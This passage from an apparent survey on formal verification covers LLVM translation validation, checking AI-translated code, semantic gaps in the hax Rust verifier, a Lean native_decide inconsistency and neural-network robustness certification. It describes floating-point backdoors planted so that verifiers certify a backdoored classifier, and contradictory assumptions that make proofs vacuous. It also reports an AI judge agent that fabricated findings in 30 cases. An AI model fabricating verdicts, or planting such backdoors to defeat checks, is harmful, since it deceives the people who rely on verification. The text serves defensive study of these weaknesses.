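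Some of the bugs were plain programming errors. Others came from disagreement about what LLVM code means, since the official reference is written in English. The `select` instruction picks one of two values according to a condition, and the reference was vague about what happens when poison is involved. It allowed at least five readings. Different parts of the compiler used several of them, and this inconsistency led to wrong machine code in real programs.

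Two of the readings show why this could go on unnoticed. In one, poison in the value that `select` does not pick has no effect. Turning an if-statement into a `select` is then correct, because the if-statement would not have used that value either. But turning "if *c* then true, else *b*" into the logical operation "*c* or *b*" is wrong, because when *c* is true and *b* is poison, the first gives "true" and the second gives poison. In the other reading, poison in any of the three operands makes the result poison, so the second rewrite is correct and the first is wrong. A compiler that uses both optimizations could therefore break a program even if each was written carefully.

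A solver can't determine which reading is right, so Lopes and colleagues had to explain the options to LLVM's developers and get them to agree on one before anyone could say which code needed fixing. Lopes and colleagues contributed eight changes to the reference. At least one other question was still open in 2021: what happens when a program reinterprets the bits of a floating-point "not a number" value as an integer. Either answer would make some of LLVM's existing optimizations incorrect.

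Alive2 also misses errors that appear only after many loop passes, because it copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times and checks only runs that stay within that number. Some optimizations merge 32 passes of a loop into one, so to check two passes of the new loop, Alive2 must copy the old one at least 64 times. It also models only as many separate memory blocks as the unrolled function can touch. The 2021 version could not handle conversions between pointers and integers, and it assumed that a called function never changes its caller's local variables, even if it receives their address.

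Alive2 replaced each feature it did not support with an unknown operation, and it did not report apparent bugs that depended on that operation. Its designers accepted that they would miss some bugs in order to avoid false alarms. So when Alive2 finds nothing wrong, the translation may still contain a bug that involves an unsupported feature.

AI models can now remove some of them. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, in which ordinary software writes the refinement theorem and the routine parts of its proof in Lean, and GPT-5.5 writes the rest of the proof. Trivet accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel accepts it, no placeholders remain, the proof uses only the standard axioms, and the AI model has not altered the theorem or the definitions of the two programs.

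Of 148 LLVM optimizations, Trivet proved all 74 correct ones and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. The number of loop iterations no longer needs a bound, because Lean supports induction. One example replaces a loop that divides by repeated subtraction with a single division. The AI model's invariant is that the number of subtractions already done plus the number remaining equals the quotient, so the proof covers any number of iterations.

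Alive2 could be compared directly with Trivet on 30 of the correct optimizations, and it proved 20 of them within the two-hour limit. Half of the 30 were included because they are hard for solvers. Alive2 needed less than a second for each optimization in the easy half, and Trivet about eight minutes. But Alive2 could not prove in two hours that (*x* / *y*) · *y* ≤ *x* always holds for 32-bit unsigned division, which Trivet proved in under six minutes. Trivet has a narrower scope than Alive2, since it handles only integers, does not model memory, and supports only one simple kind of loop.

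Both tools stop before LLVM generates machine code. *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, by Berger, Briles and colleagues, extends validation to the stage that produces code for 64-bit ARM processors.

### Code translated by AI models

A validator compares a program before and after a change, so it does not matter who or what proposed the change. Unmodified, Alive2 or Trivet could check the rewrites of an AI model that optimizes LLVM code. Translation from one programming language to another is harder to validate, because the validator needs definitions of both languages in the same terms. Most tools for this rely on tests instead.

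In *Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models*, Zhang, David and colleagues (2025) translated eight Go projects into Rust, the largest with 9,700 lines. Their tool, Oxidizer, records the inputs and outputs of each Go function while the project's own tests run, then checks that the Rust version gives the same outputs for the same inputs. On average, 73% of the functions passed. The paper calls these functions validated, but the tool only showed that they agree on the recorded inputs.

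One function that passed was wrong. The Go original counts the characters in a string, and the Rust version counts bytes. The two counts are equal for plain English text, which was all the tests contained, but they differ for an emoji, which is one character but takes four bytes.

The example comes from *MatchFixAgent*, in which Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often this happens. They took 2,219 function-translation pairs from earlier projects, covering six language pairs, and had an AI agent analyze each translation, write new tests and give a verdict. The agent and the earlier validation methods both reached a verdict on 1,571 translations, and they agreed on 72.8% of these.

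The team then inspected a sample of the disagreements by hand. In 92 of them, the earlier method had declared the translation equivalent and the agent had not. The earlier method was wrong in 49 of the 92, or 53%. Its overall error rate when declaring equivalence is probably much lower, since the sample contains only disputed cases, but that rate is unknown because nobody inspected the translations that both had declared equivalent.

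The earlier methods accepted incorrect translations or rejected correct ones in 88 of the inspected cases. In 42 of these, the tests were not thorough enough. In another 27, the validator incorrectly converted the test inputs from one language to the other. For instance, Oxidizer sometimes turned a Go character into a different character in Rust, so the two functions received different inputs.

The AI agent was also unreliable as a judge. It was wrong in 57 of the inspected cases, and in 30 of those it had made something up. On a set of human-written translations from larger projects, it was right in only one in eight of the inspected disagreements. The team used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind current AI models, so a repeat today would likely go better, but the agent's judgment still wouldn't prove that a translation is correct. In *Neuro-Symbolic Code Translation and Validation*,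 a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Ibrahimzada (2026) concludes that AI models must be combined with program analysis and rigorous validation to translate code dependably.

Kim and colleagues went further and proved refinement for translations from C to Rust. No existing formal semantics describes both languages in the same terms, so their tool, R2C2, compiles both programs to LLVM IR. An AI agent then writes a proof that the Rust program refines the C program, and Rocq checks it. The proof uses a relation between the two programs' states, which has to match data that they store differently. For example, a list may be a bare array in C, while Rust also stores its length and capacity. The relation requires both to represent the same abstract list.

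GPT-6 Sol translated 519 C programs, which averaged 13 lines. Kim and colleagues also ran two older tools, VERT and RustAssure, on the same translations. VERT combines random tests with an exhaustive check of short runs, and RustAssure explores as many paths through the program as it can within a time limit.

| Result | R2C2 | VERT | RustAssure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 486 | 158 | 147 |
| Reported a difference | 26 | 132 | 74 |
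| No result | 7 | 229 | 298 |

The R2C2 column is the only one where "accepted" means the translation was proved correct for all permitted inputs. VERT also reported differences for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct, and none of these differences was real. In 65 cases, VERT had run the programs on invalid inputs, such as an array with the wrong length. In 32, it had required equal outputs where refinement would have been enough.

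Three of the 26 differences that R2C2 reported were genuine. In one, the C program stores the length of a string in a 32-bit integer. For a string of 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length is 3, so the program processes only three characters. The Rust version shortens the length the same way, but then goes through the whole string and crashes. The other two differences appear only when memory runs out, when the C program gets a null pointer and continues but the Rust version stops. Ordinary tests would rarely reach any of these cases, and some users may not mind the last two.

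The other 23 reports were false alarms, which came from checking LLVM code instead of the source. The full argument is a chain, in which ⊑ means "refines":

Rust machine code ⊑ Rust's LLVM code ⊑ C's LLVM code ⊑ C source

R2C2 proves the middle link, and the outer two hold if the compilers are correct. The LLVM code compiled from C allows fewer behaviors than the C source, so R2C2's check is stricter than correctness requires. It may reject a good translation, but it will not accept a bad one. For example, one of the C programs computes `sum + 1`, which is undefined when `sum` is 2,147,483,647, so a Rust translation may do anything in that case. But the C compiler had compiled the addition to wrap around, and the Rust version did something else.

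The proofs also depend on hand-written models of 103 library functions and LLVM built-ins. R2C2 assumes, without proof, that each Rust library function behaves as stated. People chose which inputs count as valid. Before the proof begins, another AI agent decides which C argument corresponds to which Rust argument. Kim and colleagues do not list this agent in the trusted base, but its decision becomes part of the theorem, so the kernel cannot check whether the pairing is the intended one.

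The average validation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91. Larger programs took much longer. For an image library with 312 lines of C, the proofs took 12.6 hours for reading files and 7 hours for writing them. At present, proofs cover translations of small programs, and anyone who uses an AI model to translate a project of Oxidizer's size has to rely on tests for most of it.

### Errors in the language definitions

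Every validator interprets programs using a formal definition of their language, and that definition can be wrong. The harm an error does depends on where the definition appears in the argument.

In the seL4 work, the definition of C links two proofs. One shows that the C code refines the specification, and the other shows that the machine code refines the C code. Together they show that the machine code refines the specification, and C does not appear in that conclusion. If the team had misread the C standard, both proofs would contain the same misreading. This might make one of them fail, but if both succeed, the conclusion still holds. Sewell and colleagues point out that it no longer matters whether their semantics or the compiler follows the standard, so long as the two match each other. The ARM model has no such protection because it is at the end of the chain, so a mistake in it could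 make the conclusion false for real processors.

Alive2 and Trivet compare one LLVM program with another and use the same definition of LLVM code to interpret both. R2C2 also uses a single definition of LLVM code for its C and Rust sides. An error in such a definition affects both programs alike, so the comparison may show no difference.

Suppose a validator's definition treats machine integers as unbounded. The formulas *lo* + (*hi* − *lo*) / 2 and (*lo* + *hi*) / 2 then give the same midpoint for all *lo* ≤ *hi*. An AI model optimizing a binary search proposes replacing the first with the second to save a subtraction. The solver finds no input on which they differ, so the validator approves a change that puts the overflow bug back into a correct program.

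## Differences in meaning between the running program and its formal model

A semantic mismatch occurs when a construct means one thing in the source language and another in the language of the proof, as the plus sign does in the binary search example.

A mismatch is dangerous when it breaks refinement, meaning the program can do something the formal model does not allow, because the proof does not cover that behavior. If the model instead allows behaviors the program does not have, some true properties of the program become impossible to prove, and the verification tool may report bugs that do not exist. A formal model can also contain a contradiction, which makes every statement about it provable, including false ones.

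Mismatches also differ in what the translation changes or leaves out:

| What changes | In the running program | In the formal model |
|---|---|---|
| Number ranges | Integers have a fixed width, and a sum that does not fit wraps around or stops the program | Integers are unbounded, or every overflow stops the program |
| Loops and termination | A loop may run forever | Every function must end, or the proof covers only runs that do |
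| References and destructors | Two names can refer to the same memory, and cleanup code runs when a value goes out of use | Each name has its own value, and the cleanup code is missing |
| Library operations | The library's code runs | The operation has a name and a type but no definition |
| Assumptions in the code | They have no effect | They count as established facts |
| Rounding | Numbers have limited precision | Numbers are exact |

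*Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes mismatches of every kind in this table except rounding, all in hax, a tool that translates Rust into the languages of several provers.

### How hax translates Rust into F*

The French company Cryspen develops hax with researchers at Aarhus University, mainly for cryptographic code. Its library libcrux contains Rust versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards that should withstand quantum computers, the first for exchanging keys and the second for signing messages. Cryspen has verified many of their core modules in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. Like Dafny, F* relies on the solver Z3. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues report in *hax* that OpenSSH and Mozilla have adopted the ML-KEM code.

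AI models have begun to supply proofs for code lifted this way. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a pipeline in which hax or a similar tool, Aeneas, translates Rust code into Lean, and AI provers then work on the proofs.

The translation to F* has three stages. A frontend plugs into the Rust compiler and takes the program from it as a syntax tree. At that point the compiler has worked out the types but has not yet inserted the code that cleans up values after use. An engine then rewrites the tree in a series of phases, each of which removes a feature that F*'s pure functions lack. Finally, a backend writes out the result as F*. A loop that adds up *n* numbers comes out roughly like this:

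```
Rust                            F* (simplified)
let mut s: u32 = 0;             let s = fold_range 0 n
for i in 0..n {                     (fun s i -> s +! a.[i])
    s = s + a[i];                   0
}
```

The Rust variable `s` changes on every pass through the loop. Variables in pure F* code never change, so the engine replaces the loop with `fold_range`. On each pass, `fold_range` calls a function that takes the old sum and returns the new one. The operation `+!` is addition that F* accepts only with a proof that the sum fits in 32 bits.

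A proof about the F* text applies to the Rust program only if three unproved things are correct: the engine's phases (35 of them, according to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade*), the F* versions of Rust's library operations, and the annotations that developers write in their code. Bhargavan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal guarantee for the translation. Proving it correct would require formal definitions of Rust and of every target language, so they test it instead. They translate a program's tests along with the program, run both versions and compare the results. As with Oxidizer's translations from Go to Rust, this checks the translation only on the inputs in the tests.

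In April 2026, Symbolic Software, the security firm behind Kobeissi's paper, presented five demonstrations against hax. It had spent the previous two months reporting bugs in Cryspen's projects. The firm wrote the demonstration programs itself rather than taking them from libcrux. Each had to compile as valid Rust, translate to F* without a warning and pass ordinary tests, but contain a security problem that the F* proof does not reveal.

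### Loops about which nothing can be proved

F* and Lean require functions used in proofs to terminate. If a function *f* could satisfy *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + 1 by never returning, subtracting *f*(*x*) from both sides would give 0 = 1. For each `while` loop, the developer therefore supplies a measure, a natural number that decreases on every pass, such as the gap between *lo* and *hi* in binary search.

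If the developer supplies no measure, hax fills in the constant 0. F* then has to prove that 0 < 0 before it can use the loop body, so it can't derive any facts about what the loop does.

One demonstration applies this to signing with ML-DSA. The signer computes

*z* = *y* + *c* · *s*₁

where *s*₁ is part of the secret key, *y* is a random mask, and *c* depends on the message. If an entry of *z* is too large, it gives away something about *s*₁. The signer therefore throws such a *z* away and tries again with a new mask. According to Symbolic Software, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures if the signer skipped this step.

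The Rust program in the demonstration discards the values it should, but the F* version cannot show this. Symbolic Software adds that a malicious developer could reverse the loop's condition, so that the program returns exactly those values, and F* would not detect the change. Ordinary tests would detect it, though, because some of the signatures would fail verification.

The missing measure does not by itself produce a false proof. An impossible condition should make the check fail, and in Lean it does. Cryspen's *Verifying a while loop in Hax/Lean* (2026), a tutorial published three months before the study, works through Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. Without a measure, Lean reports four unproved goals, and two of them require proving that 0 is smaller than 0. Once the developer names the shrinking number as the measure, all four can be proved with some manual work.

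The ML-DSA program also failed the full F* check. Symbolic Software attributes this to a limitation in how F* handles recursive definitions inside other definitions, which it says is unrelated to the demonstration. According to the firm, projects that use hax usually put modules with `while` loops on a list of modules that F* accepts without full verification. This is dangerous because a reader who sees that a project passed may not know about the list.

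Symbolic Software says the default measure can be fixed in one line, and it told the developers about the problem before publishing. However, a better default would not prove that this loop ends. The next random mask may be no better than the last, so no obvious number shrinks on each pass. The developer could limit the number of attempts or prove only partial correctness, which requires the result to be right if the loop ends and so also holds for a loop that never ends.

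Even a complete proof about the loop would show only that the returned *z* is small enough. The security argument also requires that the distribution of *z* over many signatures does not depend on the key. Like the secrecy properties that refinement can lose, this is a property of many runs. hax has a separate backend for proofs about probabilities, which produces input for the SSProve prover.

A second demonstration lacks a measure too, and it has another problem. ML-KEM draws random numbers and keeps only those below 3,329. The demonstration's loop also returns early if it runs out of randomness. For loops of this form, hax uses an F* operation that has a type but no definition of what it does, so a correct measure would not help. This program failed the full check for the same reason as the signing program.

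### Overflow in debug and release builds

Rust developers usually compile a program as either a debug build or a release build. In a debug build, an integer overflow stops the program, which is called a panic. In a release build, which is what users normally get, the number wraps around. The F* operation `+!` matches the debug build's behavior.

Symbolic Software's demonstration uses Barrett reduction, a way of computing remainders without a division instruction, whose running time could leak a secret. Cryspen's version for ML-KEM approximates the quotient by multiplying by 20,159 and dividing by 2²⁶, since 20,159 / 2²⁶ is very close to 1 / 3,329:

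*q* = ⌊(20,159 · *x* + 2²⁵) / 2²⁶⌋,  *r* = *x* − 3,329 · *q*

The precondition is that *x* lies between −2²⁶ and 2²⁶ (about ±67 million). The postcondition is that *r* lies strictly between −3,329 and 3,329 and leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by 3,329.

If a caller violates the precondition by passing *x* = 2,147,468,668, the smallest positive input that overflows, the quotient *q* is 645,084. Then 3,329 · *q* is 2,147,484,636, which is 989 more than a signed 32-bit integer can hold. A debug build panics. In a release build, the product wraps to a negative number, the subtraction wraps back, and the function returns −15,968. This result is congruent to *x* modulo 3,329, but its magnitude is nearly five times what the postcondition allows. Later steps that rely on that limit can also overflow and produce wrong results.

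Cryspen described the difference long before the study. *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, 2024) explains that an overflow panics in debug mode and may give an unexpected result in release mode. Cryspen therefore requires a proof that no operation overflows. With such a proof, the two builds agree on every input that meets the precondition, so modeling the debug build is a reasonable choice.

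The mismatch matters only when unverified code calls the function with an input outside the permitted range. Symbolic Software says such callers exist and recommends an option to translate Rust's `+` as wrapping addition. That would bring the formal model closer to the release build, but it alone would not protect these callers, because the theorem would still cover only inputs that meet the precondition. Protecting them requires either verifying them too or having the function check its input when it runs.

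### False assumptions and operations without a definition

Developers can write `assume!(P)` in Rust code that they intend to verify with hax. The Rust compiler generates no code for it, and F* treats *P* as a fact. This lets a developer postpone proving a difficult step, much like `sorry` in Lean.

Symbolic Software's demonstration prepares a secret number for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. The standard says to clear the top bit of the last byte. The program sets it instead, and then assumes that it is clear:

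```
s[31] = s[31] | 0x80;
assume!((s[31] & 0x80) == 0);
```

The hexadecimal number `0x80` is 128, a byte with only its top bit set. After the first line, `s[31] & 0x80` is always 128. The second line adds the assumption that it is 0, so F* now has two contradictory facts.

Any claim *Q* follows from a contradiction. If *A* and not-*A* are both facts, then "*A* or *Q*" holds because *A* holds. Since *A* also does not hold, *Q* must. F* can therefore prove every later claim in the function, whatever the code does. The program still produces valid signatures, so a test that signs and verifies a message passes. To find the bug, a test would have to check the prepared number itself.

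This demonstration is the clearest case of an accepted proof that means nothing, but also the easiest to guard against. hax translates the assumption as documented, and Symbolic Software lists this behavior as a feature, not a bug. The vericoding benchmark searched each solution for `sorry`, and a similar script could search Rust code for `assume!`. Symbolic Software suggests that hax should use Z3 to check whether a new assumption contradicts the facts F* already has. This check would catch the Ed25519 program but miss false assumptions that lead to no contradiction, such as a claim that callers never pass an empty list.

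The remaining demonstration, which contains no bug, uses ChaCha20, an encryption method that repeatedly rotates the bits of 32-bit numbers to the left by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library for hax specifies that the rotation operation takes a 32-bit number and a distance and returns a 32-bit number, but not which number it returns. A program that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places instead would be a weak cipher, but Symbolic Software says it would pass the same check.

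The weak program, which rotates by 15 places instead of 16, would pass a check for panics. It would fail a check against a ChaCha20 specification that used the same undefined rotation operation with the correct distances, because F* cannot prove that the two rotations give the same result without a definition of rotation. If the specification described rotation through shifts instead, F* could not prove that either the weak program or the correct one matched it. An undefined operation therefore mostly limits what people can prove, and the risk is that they think a proof covers more than it does.

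In the integer library, 113 operations (about 19%) have no definition. Symbolic Software notes that HACL*, an older verified library, defines rotation through shifts without trouble.

### References and destructors

Symbolic Software has not demonstrated the mismatches it considers hardest to repair. One comes from removing references. If a Rust function changes its argument through a mutable reference, hax turns it into a function that returns the changed value, which the caller uses from then on. This is usually faithful, because Rust does not let other code read or change a value while a mutable reference to it is in use. Hax is supposed to reject code when it cannot remove a reference safely, for example when a function returns a mutable reference.

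The formal model that hax produces also lacks destructors, the code that runs automatically when a value goes out of use. A cryptographic program may use a destructor to overwrite a secret key in memory. hax takes the program from the compiler before the compiler adds the calls to destructors, so a proof about the model cannot show that the program erases the key. Kobeissi's firm says that fixing this would require hax to take the program from a later stage of the compiler, as Aeneas does.

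### Full checking and Cryspen's position

Symbolic Software ran the F* checker on all five programs. The Barrett reduction, Ed25519 and ChaCha20 programs passed the full check, and the two programs with `while` loops did not. Among the three that passed, F* accepted a false claim about the code only for Ed25519. The Barrett proof is correct for inputs that meet the precondition, and the ChaCha20 proof is correct but does not cover the rotations.

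The firm also found that hax provides real verification for `for` loops over a fixed range, arithmetic with explicit limits, and arrays whose positions are known in advance. Much cryptographic code has this form. Each addition and multiplication produces a condition that F* must prove. F* must also prove each function's postconditions, and it rejected functions that violated them.

Cryspen does not appear to have replied to the study directly. Two months before it, Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, listed hax among the things libcrux users must trust, along with F*, the Rust compiler, system libraries and unverified code, so both sides agree that the translator is part of the trusted base. Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. A week later, Symbolic Software (2026) reported a wrong specification in libcrux that made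 some of the axioms behind its proofs false.

Some of Cryspen's later work is relevant to the study's complaints. Cryspen's *This Month in Hax* (July 2026) announced that the Lean version of hax would use Aeneas for translation, but the F* version still uses the old engine. hax 0.4, which includes this change, also reports an error when it cannot translate a specification, instead of silently dropping it.

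Cryspen has also replaced most of its handwritten library definitions with simplified Rust versions, which hax translates for every prover. Developers can run these versions and the real Rust library on the same random inputs and compare the results. The tests must exercise every line, with a few exceptions. But the definitions cover only about a fifth of the items in 35 of the 55 modules of Rust's core library, and the most basic operations still have handwritten definitions for each prover.

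### A Lean string operation with two definitions

A program written in Lean itself can also have two meanings, because proofs use a function's logical definition, while compiled programs may use a separate, faster implementation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes how, in September 2026, the security company's researchers were using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review when they found a function whose definition and implementation disagreed.

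The function extracts part of a string, given a start and an end position. For one byte at a position far beyond the end of the string "a truly marvelous proof", the logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The two versions differed only at extremely large positions, which no ordinary test would cover.

This is enough to derive a contradiction if a proof can use both versions. For claims that a computation can settle, Lean has a tactic called `native_decide`, which compiles the claim, runs the resulting program, and accepts the claim if the answer is "true". This is much faster than step-by-step evaluation in the kernel. Here, `native_decide` established that the piece equals the whole string, while ordinary evaluation established that the piece is empty. So the empty string equals a string of 23 characters, and 0 = 23. Both Fermat's Last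 Theorem and its negation then follow in a few lines.

The kernel worked correctly. It cannot run compiled code, so `native_decide` adds the result of the computation as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms that a theorem depends on. For the false proof, it listed Lean's three standard axioms and a fourth whose name contained `native_decide`. The fourth axiom shows that the proof relies on the compiler and the fast implementations being correct.

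Accepting only proofs that use standard axioms therefore blocks the trick. Trivet, the tool that validates LLVM optimizations, follows this rule, so it would have rejected this proof. The rule also rejects legitimate proofs that use `native_decide` to save time.

The list of axioms does not help someone who runs a verified Lean program. Suppose a developer uses this function in a program and proves, with standard axioms only, that the function returns the empty string for positions beyond the end. The theorem is true of the logical definition, but the compiled program still returns the whole string. If the string contains a password, the program reveals it despite the proof.

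The problem affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report, and they fixed the mismatch between the two definitions five days after the report.

### How a neural network becomes a set of constraints

People also try to prove properties of neural networks themselves, most often of image classifiers. A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants called biases. Most layers then replace negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU.

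A common property to prove is robustness, which means that small changes to the input do not change the answer. A network is robust at input *x* for distance *ε* if it gives every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε* the same class as *x*.

Consider a network with one input *x* and one intermediate value *h* = max(0, 2*x* − 1). The score for "cat" is *h*, and the score for "dog" is always 0.5. At *x* = 1, "cat" wins by 1 to 0.5. To check robustness for *ε* = 0.2, a verifier looks for numbers that satisfy these constraints:

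```
0.8 ≤ x' ≤ 1.2
a = 2x' − 1
h ≥ 0,   h ≥ a,   and (h = 0 or h = a)
h ≤ 0.5
```

The last line means that "dog" wins or ties. But *x′* is at least 0.8, so *a* and *h* are both at least 0.6. The constraints therefore have no solution, and the network is robust at this input.

An SMT solver can handle such constraints, as can an optimizer that represents each "or" by a variable that is either 0 or 1. Large networks have so many of these choices that solving the constraints can take very long. Faster verifiers only compute a range for each value in the network. For example, if *x′* lies between 0.8 and 1.2, then *a* lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and so does *h*. On larger networks the ranges tend to become wider than necessary, so such a verifier may fail to prove that a robust network is robust.

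The variables in these constraints are real numbers. Deployed networks calculate in floating point, where a number has limited precision. Single precision, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 exactly, but not 16,777,217, which it rounds back down. So in single precision:

- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In single precision, the 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Both give 1 with real numbers and in double precision, the 64-bit format. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the precision and on the order of the additions. Graphics processors often set that order when they spread the work over many units.

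### Attacks that exploit rounding

In 2020, Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit rounding to make a network misclassify inputs for which a verifier had declared it robust. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this attack works only if the verifier and the network calculate at different precision. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes numerical errors in the verifier's optimizer. These errors make the verifier wrong even about the network computed in exact real arithmetic, so the fault is in the verifier, not in the translation.

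Szász and colleagues attacked verifiers that handle their own rounding correctly. To a network that recognizes handwritten digits, they added a neuron that computes 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216. The neuron outputs 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and they connected it so that one of these values switches on a backdoor. The network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other.

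Other backdoors depended on the order of addition. One neuron adds 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it. Calculated from left to right, the result is 512. If the large number is added first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. A verifier that calculates from left to right gets exactly 512 and does not account for the possible result of 0.

The team tried these networks on eight verifiers in ten configurations. A verifier passed if it declared none of the backdoored network's answers robust.

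| Backdoor depends on | Configurations that missed it | Did it switch on in the tested setups? |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10 of 10 | Yes |
| Order, easy to detect | 0 of 10 | Yes, in several |
| Order, harder | 6 of 10 | Yes, in one of eight |
| Order, hardest (the 512 ones) | 10 of 10 | No |

Changing only the batch size had a large effect on the network with the easy backdoor. Using the same software library on a graphics processor, the network got 0.11% of the images right when it received them one at a time and 98.11% when it received them in batches of ten. The verifiers caught this backdoor. The hardest backdoor is less worrying in practice because Szász and colleagues found no setup that triggered it, though they argue that a verifier should cover every order of operations that might occur.

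Using more precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, because it only gives a more accurate answer about the real-number network. A verifier that exactly follows the deployed network's precision and order of operations can be sound, but only if that order is fixed. If the order varies, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result, which Szász and colleagues suspect is computationally intractable in general. They do not offer a verifier that does this.

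Another approach is to verify the program that implements the network, including its floating-point operations, instead of the network as a mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, while CBMC gave 371 correct and 121 wrong. Adding models of mathematical functions from the musl library reduced CBMC's wrong verdicts to 25. The results suggest that missing library definitions cause wrong verdicts here too, and that even tools that avoid wrong verdicts leave most tasks unsolved.

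### A verified certifier that issued false certificates

All of these backdoors require someone to plant them. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) also examined ordinary networks. The paper studies a formally verified certifier built by Tobler and colleagues. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

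The certifier uses a number *L* that limits how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads another by a margin *m*, a change of size *ε* can reduce that lead by at most *L* · *ε*. The certifier declares an input robust if, for every other class,

*m* > *L* · *ε*

*L* is usually an overestimate, but Murray found that the slack does not always absorb the network's rounding errors. For each of three image classifiers, a search produced 30 pairs of inputs that refute the certifier's verdict. The distances in these pairs were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search through the certified test images found no false certificates. For these networks, the certificates were effectively sound in normal use, although the certifier never checks how large the rounding errors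 are.

Murray then deliberately made the rounding errors large by adding an extra bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer, and biases to the output layer that cancel it. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so 1,000,003.14 is rounded to 1,000,003.125, and subtracting the million leaves 3.125 instead of 3.14. These errors add up over all the neurons in the layer.

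The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier declared it robust on 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. The same alteration produced 204 false certificates for a classifier of clothing and 370 for a classifier of color photographs, or 7.9% of the certificates issued for the latter. The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss such images. Someone who receives a network from an untrusted source therefore cannot rely on the certificates, even though the certifier's proof contains no error.

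Increasing *L* would not fix this, because rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray's own certifier keeps *L* and adds a separate limit on how far rounding can move the scores for any input within distance *ε*. It also makes sure that no intermediate value overflows. The lead then has to exceed the two limits combined.

This certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted. It takes milliseconds per image, and on most of the networks it certified almost as many correctly classified images as a check that ignores rounding. The gap was larger for the color photographs, but measuring the network at higher precision before deployment closed most of it. The method assumes standard rounding to the nearest number and excludes networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

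AI models helped Murray write the Rocq proofs of the theory, and Murray checked the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements by hand. The certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program, which Murray has not verified, so a bug in it could still produce a false certificate.

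## Formal statements that do not say what was meant

Murray checked definitions and theorem statements by hand because no proof could have replaced that work. A proof relates formal objects to one another. To prove that a formal statement *F* means the same as an English sentence *N*, someone would first have to express *N* formally and then check that the new version is faithful to *N*. Any further formal version would need the same check.

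Faithfulness can still be defined in terms of what people accept. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start from the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing *N*. If *I* is one of these, drawn at random, then *F* is faithful up to an error of *ε* when

P(*F* ↔ *I* is provable) ≥ 1 − *ε*

Nobody can list all the acceptable statements, so this standard is a goal rather than a test. It is also too loose, because if *F* and *I* are both provable, then so is *F* ↔ *I*, whatever they are about. By this standard, 1 + 1 = 2 is a faithful translation of Fermat's Last Theorem, now that both have proofs in Lean. A useful comparison has to restrict the proof, for example by requiring the proof of *I* to use *F*.

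### Four kinds of wrong specification

Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The specification is too weak, meaning that it allows results nobody wants. It must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. Requiring only the same length would still allow the program to return a list of zeros.

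A vacuous specification covers no inputs at all. Suppose the author wants to exclude empty lists but writes the precondition "length < 0" instead of "length > 0". The specification of a program *f* has the form

for every *x*: Pre(*x*) → Post(*x*, *f*(*x*))

An implication is true whenever its left side is false. No list has a negative length, so every program meets a specification of the form "if the list's length is negative, then P", and the checker accepts a proof that the program does.

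An altered statement differs slightly from the intended one but makes a different claim. "For every number there is a larger one" is true, but swapping the quantifiers gives "there is a number larger than every number", which is false. Dropping the hypothesis from "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even" also gives a false claim. People notice these alterations when the proof fails. An alteration that weakens the claim is harder to notice because the new claim is easier to prove, as when "one key opens every door" becomes "for every door there is a key that opens it".

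An incomplete specification leaves out a whole subject, such as running time, memory use or malformed input. For example, a program that sorts a list by trying every arrangement until it finds a sorted one meets even a good specification of the output. A list of 20 elements has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 77 years. Ruling out this program would require a formal model that counts steps, because conditions on the output do not limit running time.

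In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's chief architect, de Moura, argues that wrong assumptions show up as proof steps that nobody can complete. That is true when a specification demands too much. But a weak or vacuous specification makes the proof easier, so attempting the proof doesn't reveal the mistake.

### The main theorem of lean-zip

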